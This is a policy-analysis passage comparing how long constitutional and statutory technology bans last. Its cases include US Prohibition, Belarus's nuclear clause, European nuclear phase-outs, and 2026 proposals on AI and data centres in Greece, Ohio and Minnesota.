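Nobody kept statistics on illegal sales, so economists infer drinking from its consequences. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel use figures on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, rose to between 60% and 70% within several years, and was about the same just after repeal. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) found that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) found that constitutional prohibition cut deaths from cirrhosis by 10% to 20%, while the earlier state bans had very little effect.

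One economist worked on all three papers, so the differences in their results reflect method more than disagreement between opposing groups of researchers. Cirrhosis deaths were already falling before 1920, and the estimated effect of the ban depends on how much of the decline a model attributes to other causes. The most defensible conclusion is that the ban reduced drinking, especially in its first years.

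University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The longevity of dry laws* (2025) found that people born in counties under statewide or federal prohibition lived about two months longer in old age. *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues, 2023) compared people born in the 1930s in states that allowed alcohol after repeal with those born in states that stayed dry, and found that being born in a wet state raised death rates between 1990 and 2004 by 3.3%. Both studies concern alcohol bans in general, so they are not evidence for putting one in a constitution.

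Even so, Americans broke the law openly and could buy alcohol in most of the country, according to *From Prohibition to Regulation*, an article in the Milbank Quarterly. Within two years, federal officials estimated that bootlegging was a billion-dollar business. A ban can improve public health and still lose public support. Voters saw the gangs and corruption every day, but they could not see the cirrhosis deaths that Prohibition had prevented.

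### Why repeal looked impossible

Repealing Prohibition required a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress and ratification by three quarters of the states, so 13 states could block it. Kyvig (1979) notes in *Repealing National Prohibition* that the 13 smallest states had about five million people in 1920, less than 5% of the population. Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, who helped write the Eighteenth Amendment, said that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

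Opponents of the ban also thought repeal was almost impossible. The lawyer Clarence Darrow called it "well-nigh inconceivable", and the union leader Samuel Gompers called it "utterly hopeless". So for most of the 1920s they campaigned mainly against the Volstead Act's alcohol limit. The main repeal group, the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, ranked repeal third among its priorities in 1922. In December 1927 a group of businessmen and politicians, including Pierre du Pont, agreed to rebuild the association around repeal, though most observers thought the cause was hopeless. The amendment rule had protected the ban for years partly because it discouraged opponents from seeking repeal.

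### How the Twenty-first Amendment passed

In 1932 the Democrats called for repeal in their platform, while the Republicans hedged. The Democrats won by a landslide in November, mostly because of the Depression, but politicians took the result as a mandate to end Prohibition. On 5 December the outgoing House voted for repeal by 272 to 144, six votes short of the required two thirds. Of the 144 opponents, 81 were about to leave office.

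The Senate Judiciary Committee then proposed a weaker version, which would have let Congress ban saloons and sent the amendment to the state legislatures for ratification. Repeal groups strongly opposed both provisions. Many legislatures gave rural areas far more seats than their population justified, and the president of the association calculated that 132 state senators in 13 states could defeat ratification.

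Article V of the constitution gave Congress a way around this by letting it send an amendment to state conventions instead of state legislatures, a method Congress had never used. A federal judge in New Jersey had drawn attention to conventions in 1930 by ruling that the Eighteenth Amendment was void because legislatures had ratified it. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, but in 1932 both parties adopted the idea of using conventions. On 16 February 1933 the Senate changed the ratification method to conventions, removed the saloon clause by 33 votes to 32, and passed the repeal amendment by 63 to 23. The House followed four days later by 289 to 121.

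No law explained how states should hold conventions on repealing Prohibition, and constitutional lawyers disagreed about whether Congress or the states should write one. A group called the Voluntary Committee of Lawyers had a model bill ready days before the vote in Congress, when over 40 state legislatures were in session and many would not meet again for a year or more. Under the bill, voters across the whole state chose between slates of delegates pledged for or against repeal, so district boundaries could not favour either side. The conventions therefore worked as referendums. Arizona made it a misdemeanour for a delegate to break the pledge, and New Hampshire's convention finished in 17 minutes.

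Michigan voted first, on 3 April, and favoured repeal by three to one. Most states approved it by wide margins, though Tennessee did so with only 51%. Even Texas voted for repeal, and Time's *Humming Bird to Mars* reported that Sheppard's home town of Texarkana went against its senator. Nearly 21 million people voted across the country, and 72.9% of them favoured repeal. On 5 December 1933, Utah became the thirty-sixth state to ratify, 288 days after Congress proposed the amendment.

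The three-quarters rule came closer to stopping repeal than the popular vote suggests. Eleven states did not ratify in 1933, and 13 could have blocked the amendment. Only the two Carolinas voted against it. Five states never set up a convention, and the rest abandoned the process or postponed their elections once repeal was certain. A few more reluctant legislatures could have delayed repeal by a year or two. Congress kept the threshold but changed who voted by sending the amendment to state conventions instead of legislatures. Palau, by contrast, had to amend its three-quarters rule to get its treaty approved.

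### What turned the public

Historians disagree about how much the Depression contributed to repeal. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues that repeal became possible mainly because of the economic collapse. Davis adds that federal receipts had fallen to less than a third of their 1920 level, and that repeal campaigners promised about a billion dollars a year in revenue. The 1917 argument that the income tax could replace the tax on alcohol no longer held.

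State votes suggest that opinion turned against Prohibition before the 1929 stock market crash. In 1926, voters in California and Missouri refused to repeal their state Prohibition laws, by a large margin in Missouri. In April 1929, six months before the crash, Wisconsin's voters backed ending state enforcement by 350,337 to 196,402. The Depression probably explains the speed and size of the victory for repeal in 1933 better than it explains the shift in opinion.

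Entrenchment added only about eight months at the end. In March 1932 only 187 members of the House, well under half, supported a move to reconsider the ban, so an ordinary law would also have survived that vote. A majority for repeal first appeared that December. If the ban had been a statute, Congress could have lifted it in the spring of 1933, when it legalised beer. This estimate leaves out the years in which opponents did not try to end the ban, because nobody can measure that delay.

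Repeal of the Eighteenth Amendment left the federal law enforcing it without force. Courts had to dismiss every pending prosecution, including those on appeal, because the Twenty-first Amendment did not preserve them. The new amendment forbids bringing alcohol into a state in violation of its laws, so states could keep alcohol illegal, but only three re-enacted complete bans.

### The Belarusian clause

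Article 18 of Belarus's constitution, adopted in March 1994, committed the country to the aim of making its territory a nuclear-free zone and the state neutral. The article set this as an aim because nuclear weapons were still in Belarus. The Soviet Union had left 81 mobile intercontinental missiles there, and Russia removed the last of them in November 1996.

The aim of neutrality never had much effect. Belarus joined a Russian-led military alliance and let Russia run a radar station and a naval communications centre on its soil. The nuclear part of the clause did not stop Belarus from opening a Russian-built nuclear power station in 2020, because the government interpreted it as applying to weapons.

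The clause had strong protection on paper. Parliament could amend much of the constitution by itself, but the opening section, which contained Article 18, could be changed only if a majority of all registered voters approved in a referendum. That is stricter than the rule protecting Lithuania's weapons ban.

The institutions in Belarus that might have defended the ban had lost their independence long before its repeal. In November 1996 the Constitutional Court held that a referendum called by President Alexander Lukashenko on a rewritten constitution could only be advisory. Lukashenko overrode the ruling by decree, treated the result as binding and replaced the parliament with a loyal one. The court's chairman and several other judges resigned. Under the new constitution the president appointed half of the court's twelve judges, and an upper house he controlled chose the others.

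### The referendum of February 2022

Lukashenko promised constitutional reform after the disputed presidential election of August 2020, when police detained more than 30,000 people during mass protests. The authorities published the draft in late December 2021. By then the leading opposition politicians were in prison or abroad, the most-read independent news site had closed, and human rights groups counted about 1,000 political prisoners.

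Belarus held the vote on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory. Citizens abroad had no polling stations. The ballot asked one question about changes to dozens of articles, so nobody could vote on the nuclear clause separately. The changes included lifelong immunity for former presidents and a new role for the All-Belarusian People's Assembly, a large body of government supporters. Police detained about 800 people that day, many at protests against the war.

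According to the official count, turnout was 78.6%, and 65.2% of registered voters approved, or about 83% of those who voted. No independent body could check these figures. Online surveys of urban Belarusians by the British think tank Chatham House found that most respondents opposed hosting Russian nuclear weapons.

Article 18 now replaces the old aim with a statement that Belarus rules out military aggression from its territory against other states. Russian troops were attacking Kyiv from Belarus on the day voters supposedly approved this wording.

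### Delay or signal

In June 2022 President Vladimir Putin promised Belarus missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. In March 2023 he announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons there. The two countries' defence ministers signed an agreement in May, and in June he said the first warheads had arrived. Lukashenko said deliveries had finished that October. Russia keeps control of the warheads. Satellite images show new security works at a depot near Asipovichy, but no outside observer has confirmed that warheads are there. In December 2025 Russia announced that its Oreshnik missile, which can also carry nuclear warheads, had gone on duty in Belarus.

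Belarus went 25 years without nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence that the clause delayed their deployment. Russia showed little interest in putting them there during that time, and Lukashenko had publicly regretted giving up the Soviet missiles. In November 2021, while the clause was still in force, he offered to host Russian weapons. If Russia had accepted, an unenforceable aim would probably not have stopped a government that had already ignored the promise of neutrality.

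The removal of the nuclear-free aim is easier to explain as a signal to Moscow and NATO that Belarus was available to host nuclear weapons. Lukashenko was already rewriting the constitution, so deleting the aim took no extra effort. The deletion also gave neighbouring governments more than a year's warning before the first warheads reportedly arrived. A clause that a government can ignore may therefore still be useful to outsiders, as long as the government prefers to change the text before acting against it.

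If the American constitution had required four fifths of the states to ratify an amendment, repeal would have needed 39, and only 38 had ratified by the end of 1934. The ban would have lasted longer, even though almost three quarters of those who voted wanted it repealed. A higher threshold might not have protected the ban in Belarus, where officials loyal to the president counted the ballots and could have reported whatever majority the constitution required.

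## Whether constitutional bans outlast ordinary laws

No published study appears to compare how long technology bans last in constitutions and in ordinary laws, and there are too few of either for firm statistics. Political scientists have measured related things, such as how long whole constitutions last, how often countries amend them, and whether the rights in them change what governments do. A more direct comparison is with the handful of countries that restricted nuclear technology by statute, resolution or referendum, without constitutional protection.

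### How long constitutions live

A constitutional ban usually ends when the constitution does. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced the constitutions of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. Of the 792 it found, states had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and an estimated 19% of constitutions reach the age of fifty. Constitutions lasted 32 years on average in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the book that grew out of the paper, reports that only half last more than nineteen years.

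Elkins and colleagues used a survival model, the method medical statisticians use to estimate a patient's risk of death, to find out why some constitutions last longer than others. Coups and defeat in war raised the risk that a constitution would end, while an easy amendment procedure lowered it. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Elkins and colleagues attribute this difference to ambitious leaders, who will amend a constitution that stands in their way if they can, and may discard it if they can't. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another.

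The gap between 70% and 13% probably overstates what drafters could gain by choosing an easier amendment rule. The measure of ease is based on which procedures had gone with frequent amendments, after allowing for wars, wealth and other factors. Countries whose politicians bother to amend the constitution may also be countries whose politicians already respect it, and that respect could explain part of the gap.

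Even a weaker version of the finding complicates the case for a high amendment threshold. A ban can end through an amendment or through a new constitution that omits it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of a repealing amendment is 1%, the yearly risk of a new constitution is 4%, and half of all new constitutions would keep the ban. The ban then has about a 3% chance of ending each year. A stricter amendment rule might halve the risk of repeal by amendment but raise the risk of a new constitution to 6%. The ban's yearly chance of ending would then rise to about 3.5%.

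A constitutional ban can be lost when the whole constitution is replaced. This risk is lower in rich democracies, which seldom replace their constitutions, than in a country like Ecuador, which has had about twenty. A convention like the one Ecuador's voters rejected in 2025 could drop the country's ban on genetically modified crops without a separate vote on it. But a new constitution can also keep an existing ban. Swiss voters banned the alteration of human embryos in 1992, and the new constitution they approved in 1999 kept the ban.

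Brazil's 1988 constitution is flexible enough that Congress has amended it more than 130 times. Two of those amendments loosened the state's monopoly on radioactive isotopes for medicine, but neither changed the rule in the same article that limits nuclear activity to peaceful uses.

### Amendment rules and amendment habits

The evidence is disputed on whether stricter amendment rules, such as a three-quarters vote instead of a simple majority, lead to fewer amendments. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton's *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) compares formal rules with amendment culture, meaning a country's shared attitude to changing its constitution, which it measures by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. That earlier rate predicted change better than the current rule did, and higher voting thresholds were associated with more amendments. If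 Ginsburg and Melton are right, how readily Austrian politicians generally amend the constitution is a better guide to the future of Austria's nuclear ban than its two-thirds rule.

Tsebelis (2025), in *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length* and other chapters of the same book, argues that amendment rules do affect how often constitutions are amended. Countries often copy their old amendment rule into a new constitution, so a steady rate of amendment may reflect the same rule rather than the same culture. Tsebelis also argues that a strict rule makes amendments rare, whereas an easy rule only makes them possible, since politicians may not want any. Easily amended constitutions therefore vary widely in how often they are amended, and a simple average hides the effect of the rule. When he allowed for this in a study of 103 democracies, stricter rules were associated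 with fewer amendments. The relationship was strongest for amendments that country experts had graded as important, which would presumably include lifting a ban on a technology.

The bans fit his account fairly well. Austria's constitution is easy to amend, yet parliament has never changed the nuclear act, because no majority wanted to. In Palau a majority wanted an exception, but the three-quarters rule delayed it for ten years.

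Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, question whether most constitutions entrench anything. Using data on democratic countries and American states, they found that most democracies now revise their constitutions frequently. Drafters write detailed rules and keep updating them to limit the discretion of the judges and officials who apply the text. On this view, a technology ban may be an instruction to today's courts more than an attempt to bind future parliaments. Mexico's vaping amendment fits this view, since judges had kept ruling against the earlier ban, but Austria's act doesn't, because the committee behind it wanted to ensure that only a very broad majority could abandon the policy.

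Researchers disagree about whether detail is a weakness. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) lists specificity, along with flexibility and inclusion, among the features that can help a constitution last. Tsebelis calls long constitutions a bad design. He estimates how much more often a country amends its constitution than its amendment rule would lead him to expect. He calls the difference time inconsistency, because the country behaves as if it had changed its mind about how hard amendment should be. Longer constitutions tend to have more of it, but in a sample of 100 democracies, length explained only about 8% of the variation, so it is a weak guide for drafters.

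A constitution can also protect one article without making the whole document rigid. Dixon and Landau's *Tiered Constitutional Design* discusses constitutions that set stricter amendment rules for selected provisions. Lithuania's constitution does this, although its drafters left the weapons ban in the easiest tier. A strict rule for a single ban should add less to the risk of the constitution being replaced than a strict rule for everything, because a frustrated government could still amend most of what it wants to change.

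### Whether governments obey the text

A clause that survives may still have no effect. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tested the effects of six political rights. They expected rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the right to form a union, to work better than those they exercise alone.

Their later book supports this, according to Chilton and Versteeg's summary, *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*. Countries whose constitutions protect unions, political parties and religious freedom do better on measures of those rights. Constitutional rights to free speech, free movement, education and health care show no such link, nor do constitutional bans on torture. The explanation is that citizens can punish a government for breaking a rule only if they agree that it broke the rule and trust one another to act. A union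 or a church already has members, money and a motive to defend itself.

Strong unions may also have put union rights into constitutions, in which case effects attributed to the text are really the unions' achievements. Chilton and Versteeg used a statistical method that reduces this kind of selection bias but, like any method, cannot remove it entirely. Linos, reviewing the book, notes that it raises the question of whether anyone can sort rights by how much organisational support they have.

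Technology bans are not rights, so the findings carry over only by analogy. The closest parallel is the ban on torture, which a government can break in secret, just as it can a ban on nuclear weapons. A ban on nuclear power stations is easier to defend because everyone can see a breach. Unlike a right to unionise, neither kind of ban creates its own defenders. Ecuador's ban on genetically modified seeds has been effective in court largely because existing environmental and farmers' groups were willing to sue.

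Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it. Lithuania's weapons ban seems to be working the same way.

### Bans held by statute or policy

| Country | Legal form | What happened later | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Ordinary law of 1987 against nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships | The main party that had opposed the law accepted it in 1990 | In force |
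| Denmark | Parliamentary resolution of 1985 to plan energy supply without nuclear power | The government announced a study of small reactors in 2025 | No nuclear power stations |
| Italy | Referendums of 1987 and 2011 | Parliament reopened the way for reactors in 2009, and voters closed it in 2011 | No working nuclear power stations; the cabinet backed a new law in 2025 |
| Germany | Phase-out laws of 2002 and 2011 | Parliament extended reactors' lives in 2010 and reversed itself in 2011 | Last three reactors closed in April 2023; new ones still illegal |
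| Belgium | Phase-out law of 2003 | Parliament postponed most of the closures | Repealed in May 2025 |
| Finland | Ban on nuclear explosives in an ordinary law of 1987 | The country joined NATO in 2023 | Repealed in June 2026 |

New Zealand's nuclear-free law, which a simple majority in parliament could repeal, is the best evidence that a ban can last without constitutional protection. David Lange's Labour government passed it after refusing entry to an American destroyer in 1985, and the United States suspended its security guarantee in 1986. The conservative National Party opposed the ban but dropped its opposition before winning the 1990 election.

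Denmark's resolution has even less legal force. It directed the government to leave nuclear power out of its energy plans, and no court could enforce it, but it remained in place under every government of the next four decades. Denmark had no power reactors to close. It first burned coal and later built wind farms, while trading electricity with neighbours that ran reactors.

Germany and Italy both reversed their nuclear phase-outs and then reinstated them. In 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition extended the lives of German reactors by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the same parliament voted 513 to 79 to close them all by the end of 2022, a deadline later extended to April 2023. Companies that had planned around the 2010 extension sought compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion.

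In Italy's 1987 referendums, voters repealed provisions that helped the state build nuclear reactors. This was not strictly a ban, but governments read the result as a rejection of nuclear power and closed the remaining plants. Silvio Berlusconi's government brought back a nuclear programme in 2009, but 94% of those voting rejected it in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. Referendum results have some legal protection in Italy. In 2012 the Constitutional Court struck down a law on local public services because it revived rules that voters had repealed the year before, even though nothing relevant had changed since. This protection probably weakens in the years after the vote.

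Belgium abandoned its nuclear phase-out gradually. The 2003 law limited each of Belgium's seven reactors to 40 years of operation. Parliament later postponed the closure of five, and the other two shut on schedule. In May 2025 the lower house repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions.

### What the comparison can show

By a simple count, countries have reversed constitutional technology bans less often than statutory or policy bans. Leaving out Japan, whose Article 9 covers armed force in general, twelve countries in this report's table of constitutional bans have had a technology clause with no end date. Only Belarus has removed one, though Lithuania may follow in January 2027. Among the six countries with statutory or policy bans, Belgium and Finland repealed theirs, and Germany and Italy each reversed course for a time. If both groups were random draws from the same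 pool, a gap this wide would arise only about one time in fifty.

Countries tend to write a ban into the constitution when it is popular and they have little to give up, and any ban would last under those conditions. No country with a lasting constitutional ban on nuclear power ever operated a nuclear power plant, whereas Belgium, Germany and Italy were closing reactors that already supplied power. Most of the countries that banned modified crops had little or no commercial planting.

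The choice of cases also biases the comparison. Statutory bans become famous when politicians fight over them, so a list drawn from memory will contain too many reversals. A list drawn from constitutions now in force will contain too few, because it omits clauses that countries have removed.

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. Austria's ban on nuclear power and the Swiss halt on modified crops have each been in both ordinary law and the constitution, and this had no visible effect on whether they held. Both cases suggest that constitutional rank adds little while most people support a ban, but they don't show what it adds when support fades.

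Finland and Lithuania are more informative, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine turned opinion against the ban in both. Nearly every Lithuanian party favours repeal, so constitutional entrenchment has delayed it by only a few months.

### Rival explanations

Whether a ban lasts depends more on how hard the technology is to give up than on any other single factor. Denmark and Austria could easily do without reactors. Belgium got about half its electricity from its reactors, and it kept postponing their closure. Prohibition had constitutional rank, but it took a product away from millions of people and lasted less than 14 years. Germany is the main exception, since it closed working reactors during an energy crisis. A limit on frontier AI would start closer to Belgium's situation than to Denmark's, because companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the technology.

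Agreement between the parties explains why New Zealand's law survived after 1990, as well as Austria's ban and Germany's 2011 vote. This explanation is somewhat circular, because no party tries to lift a ban that all parties support. It becomes informative when a party gives up its own position, as New Zealand's National Party did because voters liked the law. Parties can also come to agree on opposing a ban, as they have in Lithuania.

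An ally's protection matters only for bans on weapons. Japan and the Philippines could renounce nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them. New Zealand kept its ban after losing the American guarantee, but it is far from any likely attacker and still had an alliance with Australia. Finland's ban, by contrast, did little harm while the country was outside NATO, but became an obstacle once membership raised the question of whether allied nuclear weapons could cross Finnish territory.

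Organised defenders matter most when a ban comes under pressure. Denmark's anti-nuclear movement, founded in 1974, had a decade to win over voters and politicians before the 1985 resolution. Belgium's Green parties were in the government that passed the phase-out law in 2003. They fell from 21 seats in the lower house to 9 in the 2024 election, and parliament repealed the law less than a year later. In Palau, a small group of women kept up the court fight over the nuclear clause after the government and the chiefs had settled.

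A ban's wording and legal rank matter most when a majority wants to lift it but lacks the votes the constitution requires. That happened in Palau, and briefly in the United States at the end of Prohibition. It would also have happened in Germany in 2010 if the nuclear phase-out had been part of the constitution. Merkel's coalition had won 332 of 622 seats, far short of two thirds, so it could not have extended the reactors' lives without the opposition. The original phase-out would then still have been in force at the time of the Fukushima accident, and the government might have owed the companies much less.

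Belgium's repeal of its nuclear phase-out law passed with 102 votes in a house of 150, enough to meet a two-thirds threshold. But the Belgian constitution also requires a general election between the decision to revise an article and the vote on its new text. If the phase-out had been in the constitution, it would probably have survived until after the election due in 2029, and opponents of nuclear power could have made it a campaign issue.

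## AI limits proposed for constitutions and city charters

No national or state constitution appears to limit the building of frontier AI. Belgium's nuclear phase-out was not protected by its constitution either, and parliament repealed it. In 2026 politicians and campaigners proposed clauses on AI, or on the data centres that run it, for the constitutions of Greece, Ohio and Minnesota and for the charters of several American cities. Only local measures have passed so far.

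### Greece's Article 5B

Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis began a revision of the Greek constitution in February 2026 and outlined its contents in May. Its dozens of changes include a new Article 5B. In the English version that Newsday carried, "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", while ensuring that its risks are reduced and its advantages fully realised. The Greek text, in Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026), is slightly weaker, with "so that" in place of "ensuring" and no word for "fully".

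Evripidis Stylianidis, the government's lead lawmaker on the revision, called the changes a long-term guardrail on the use of AI. But Article 5B states a purpose rather than a limit. It forbids nothing, and it places the duty on AI, which cannot be sued. Article 5A, by contrast, obliges the state to help people access electronic information. A government could cite Article 5B to support a strict law, because it mentions risks, or a permissive one, because it mentions advantages.

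The article might still matter in court. Greek judges must refuse to apply laws they find unconstitutional, and a company that challenged a restriction on AI as a breach of its economic freedom would have to argue that the clause about reducing AI's risks does not justify the restriction.

Prokopis Pavlopoulos, a law professor and former president of Greece, considers Article 5B redundant. In a speech reproduced in Enikos' *Παυλόπουλος* (2026), he argued that parliament could achieve everything in it by ordinary law, relying on the constitution's existing clauses on human dignity and the free development of the personality. He also said the government should already be answering for its failure to pass such laws. Article 110, translated on Ellada24, supports his argument because it puts both clauses beyond amendment, which gives them stronger protection than Article 5B would have.

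Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in To Vima that a vague mention of AI would be merely symbolic. Komaitis wanted duties that people could enforce, such as a right to challenge automated decisions and independent audits of the systems the state uses. Most of these duties would bind the Greek state as a user of AI and would not restrict companies that train models.

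### Why the next Greek parliament must decide

Revising the Greek constitution takes two parliaments, with an election in between. The first chooses which articles to revise, in two votes at least a month apart, and the second decides their new content. According to Protothema's *Step by Step* (2026), if an article wins the votes of at least 180 of the 300 members both times, the next parliament can adopt the revision with 151 votes. If it wins between 151 and 179, the next parliament needs 180.

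On 27 July 2026 the AI article won 161 votes, with 94 against and 39 members voting "present", which here meant declining to take a position for now. On 16 September it won 161 again, with 95 against and 37 voting "present". That was 19 votes short of 180, which no article in the revision reached. Most of the government's provisions had won between 158 and 161 votes in July, according to News.gr's *Στην επόμενη Βουλή θα κριθεί η τύχη της Αναθεώρησης του Συντάγματος* (2026), so the AI article did as well as almost any of them.

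The opposition mostly objected to the revision as a whole. The Yes votes came from the governing New Democracy party, some independents and one member of a small right-wing party. Mareta (2026) argues in *Greece is revising its constitution* that the government is writing its own programme into the constitution with the help of far-right votes. Skai.gr sees room for agreement on the provisions that drew many "present" votes. If everyone who voted "present" on the AI article had voted Yes, it would have had 198 votes.

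The election is due by the summer of 2027 and will change those numbers. The next parliament may also reword the article. Some constitutional scholars think the whole revision lapses if that parliament dissolves at once because no party can form a government, since Article 110 requires the next parliament to decide in its first session. The government disagrees, citing a court ruling on a different subject.

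If the article passes, removing it will be slow. The constitution forbids a new revision until five years after the last one, and repeal would again need two parliaments.

### Clauses on computers and brain data in Chile and Portugal

A statement of purpose can gain force when it comes with a specific duty, as it did in Chile. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to put scientific and technological development at the service of people, in wording close to Greece's. The amendment also requires the law to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment against the American company Emotiv and ordered it to delete the brain data that one of its headsets had recorded from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The judges had something definite to enforce because they could tell whether the company still held the data.

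Article 35 of Portugal's constitution forbids the use of computers to process data about a person's political convictions, religion, private life or ethnic origin, with exceptions for consent, for statistics and for processing that a law authorises. The article regulates what people do with computers and data, but it does not restrict how capable a system anyone may build.

### Ohio's cap on data centres

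Ohio's proposal is much more concrete than Greece's, but it concerns buildings. In March 2026 the volunteer group Conserve Ohio submitted an amendment to the state constitution that would prohibit building data centres "with an aggregate power demand exceeding 25 megawatts", according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)* (2026). Henry's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers will not be on* describes the limit as a peak load of 25 megawatts per month, which presumably means the highest demand in any month. The cap would stop most modern data centres, but the more than 200 already in Ohio could stay.

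Campaigners had to collect signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or more than 413,000. They also had to reach 5% in each of at least 44 of the state's 88 counties. The state's ballot board cleared them to start in April, and the deadline for the November ballot was 1 July. By 18 June they had a little over 70,000 signatures, about a sixth of the number required, and they decided not to submit them.

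They are now aiming for the 2027 ballot. Ohio sets no time limit on collecting signatures, so those they already have remain valid. But the number required will now depend on turnout in the November 2026 election for governor.

The amendment would need only a simple majority of the votes cast, and voters could repeal it by the same margin with a later amendment. In August 2023, Ohio voters rejected a proposal to raise this threshold to 60%. The cap would therefore bind the legislature much more than the voters, because legislators could not lift it themselves, though three fifths of each house could put repeal on the ballot.

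A Bowling Green State University poll in October 2026 found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Support for a permanent cap may be lower. Swiss voters rejected a permanent ban on releasing genetically modified organisms but later approved a five-year halt on genetically modified crops, though the rejected ban also covered much more.

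### City charters and the Trenton ruling

Some Ohio residents have tried to amend their city's charter to ban data centres. A charter is roughly a city's constitution. The council cannot change it alone, because any amendment goes to the city's voters.

In July 2026 five residents of Trenton, a small city in Butler County, filed a petition to amend the city's charter to ban the construction of data centres. It had 336 valid signatures. The council refused to put it to a vote, arguing that the city's rules required the signatures of 10% of all registered voters, or 820 people. The residents went to the Supreme Court of Ohio, and a company that was building a data centre in Trenton joined the case against them.

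The court ruled for the residents (Court News Ohio, *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*, 2026). Under the state constitution, the 10% signature requirement is based on the number of people who voted in the last municipal election. Only 1,277 people voted in November 2025, so 128 signatures were enough, and a city could not set a higher requirement. All seven justices agreed with the outcome. The residents had wanted the amendment on the 3 November ballot, but the court let the council call a special election instead, to be held 60 to 120 days after it passes the ordinance putting the amendment to a vote.

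The ruling makes it easy to propose a charter ban, or the repeal of one, in any Ohio city where few people vote in local elections. In Trenton, a developer seeking to repeal the ban would need signatures equal to the same 10% of a small turnout, and then a majority of those who voted.

Ohio's constitution lets cities regulate where data centres may go only if their rules do not conflict with general state laws. A state law on the subject could therefore override a city's ban, probably whether the ban was in the charter or in an ordinance.

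### The local votes of November 2026

Data centres were the subject of 41 local ballot measures in ten states on 3 November, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, the same threshold as the proposed state amendment. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them outright. The only result that favoured the industry came from Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

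How firmly these votes bind a council depends on their legal form, but Trapnell does not separate charter amendments from ordinances. An ordinance is a local law that a council can usually repeal itself. Several measures, in New Jersey and parts of Illinois, were advisory questions that did not oblige councils to act. More than a dozen Ohio cities had also adopted temporary moratoriums by June.

A measure in Wisconsin will require voter approval for any development there that costs more than $450 million. Like Palau's exception clause, it leaves each project to a vote, but the threshold for approval is lower.

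Most of the campaigners' complaints were about electricity, water, noise and land. A company that one city turns away can build in the next county and train the same model there. The bans may raise the cost of computing power if enough places adopt them, but they do not limit what anyone may do with it.

### Free speech for AI in Minnesota

In March 2026 a bipartisan group of Minnesota legislators introduced SF 4114, a bill to ask voters whether the state constitution should specify that "artificial intelligence does not have the right to free speech". If both houses pass the bill, the amendment would need a majority of everyone voting in the election, so leaving the question blank would count as a No. In mid-April the bill was with the senate's judiciary committee, according to *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026).

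Erin Maye Quade, one of the sponsors, pointed to a lawsuit over a Florida teenager's suicide. Character.AI, which ran the chatbot the teenager used, had argued that the First Amendment to the US constitution protected what the chatbot wrote. A federal court ruled against the company on this point, and the parties later settled. Maye Quade did not want Minnesota's constitution to shield such a company.

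John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, replied that AI is a tool, like a printing press or a camera, and that the people who use it keep their rights. The Minnesota amendment could affect their speech too. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that state constitutions traditionally add to people's liberties, whereas this amendment would reduce them.

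Coleman's objection is the more serious one, because the proposed sentence does not distinguish between a chatbot's own output and an essay that someone wrote with its help. The amendment would also not have affected the Florida case, because Character.AI relied on the federal constitution, which Minnesota cannot change.

The proposal would remove one argument that companies could use against laws restricting AI, much as Mexico's vaping amendment protected a ban that judges had kept ruling against. It would not restrict AI by itself. On a related question, Idaho and Utah have denied AI systems legal personhood by ordinary statute.

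A valid federal law can also override any state-level proposal, even one adopted into a state constitution. In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to override state laws on many uses of AI. If Congress passed a broad enough law, Ohio's cap could become unenforceable without any vote in Ohio.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strictest proposed limit on building AI is an ordinary bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes it as the first call for an outright ban by a prominent American politician. Sanders's main reason was that the leaders of AI companies themselves admit they may lose control of the technology.

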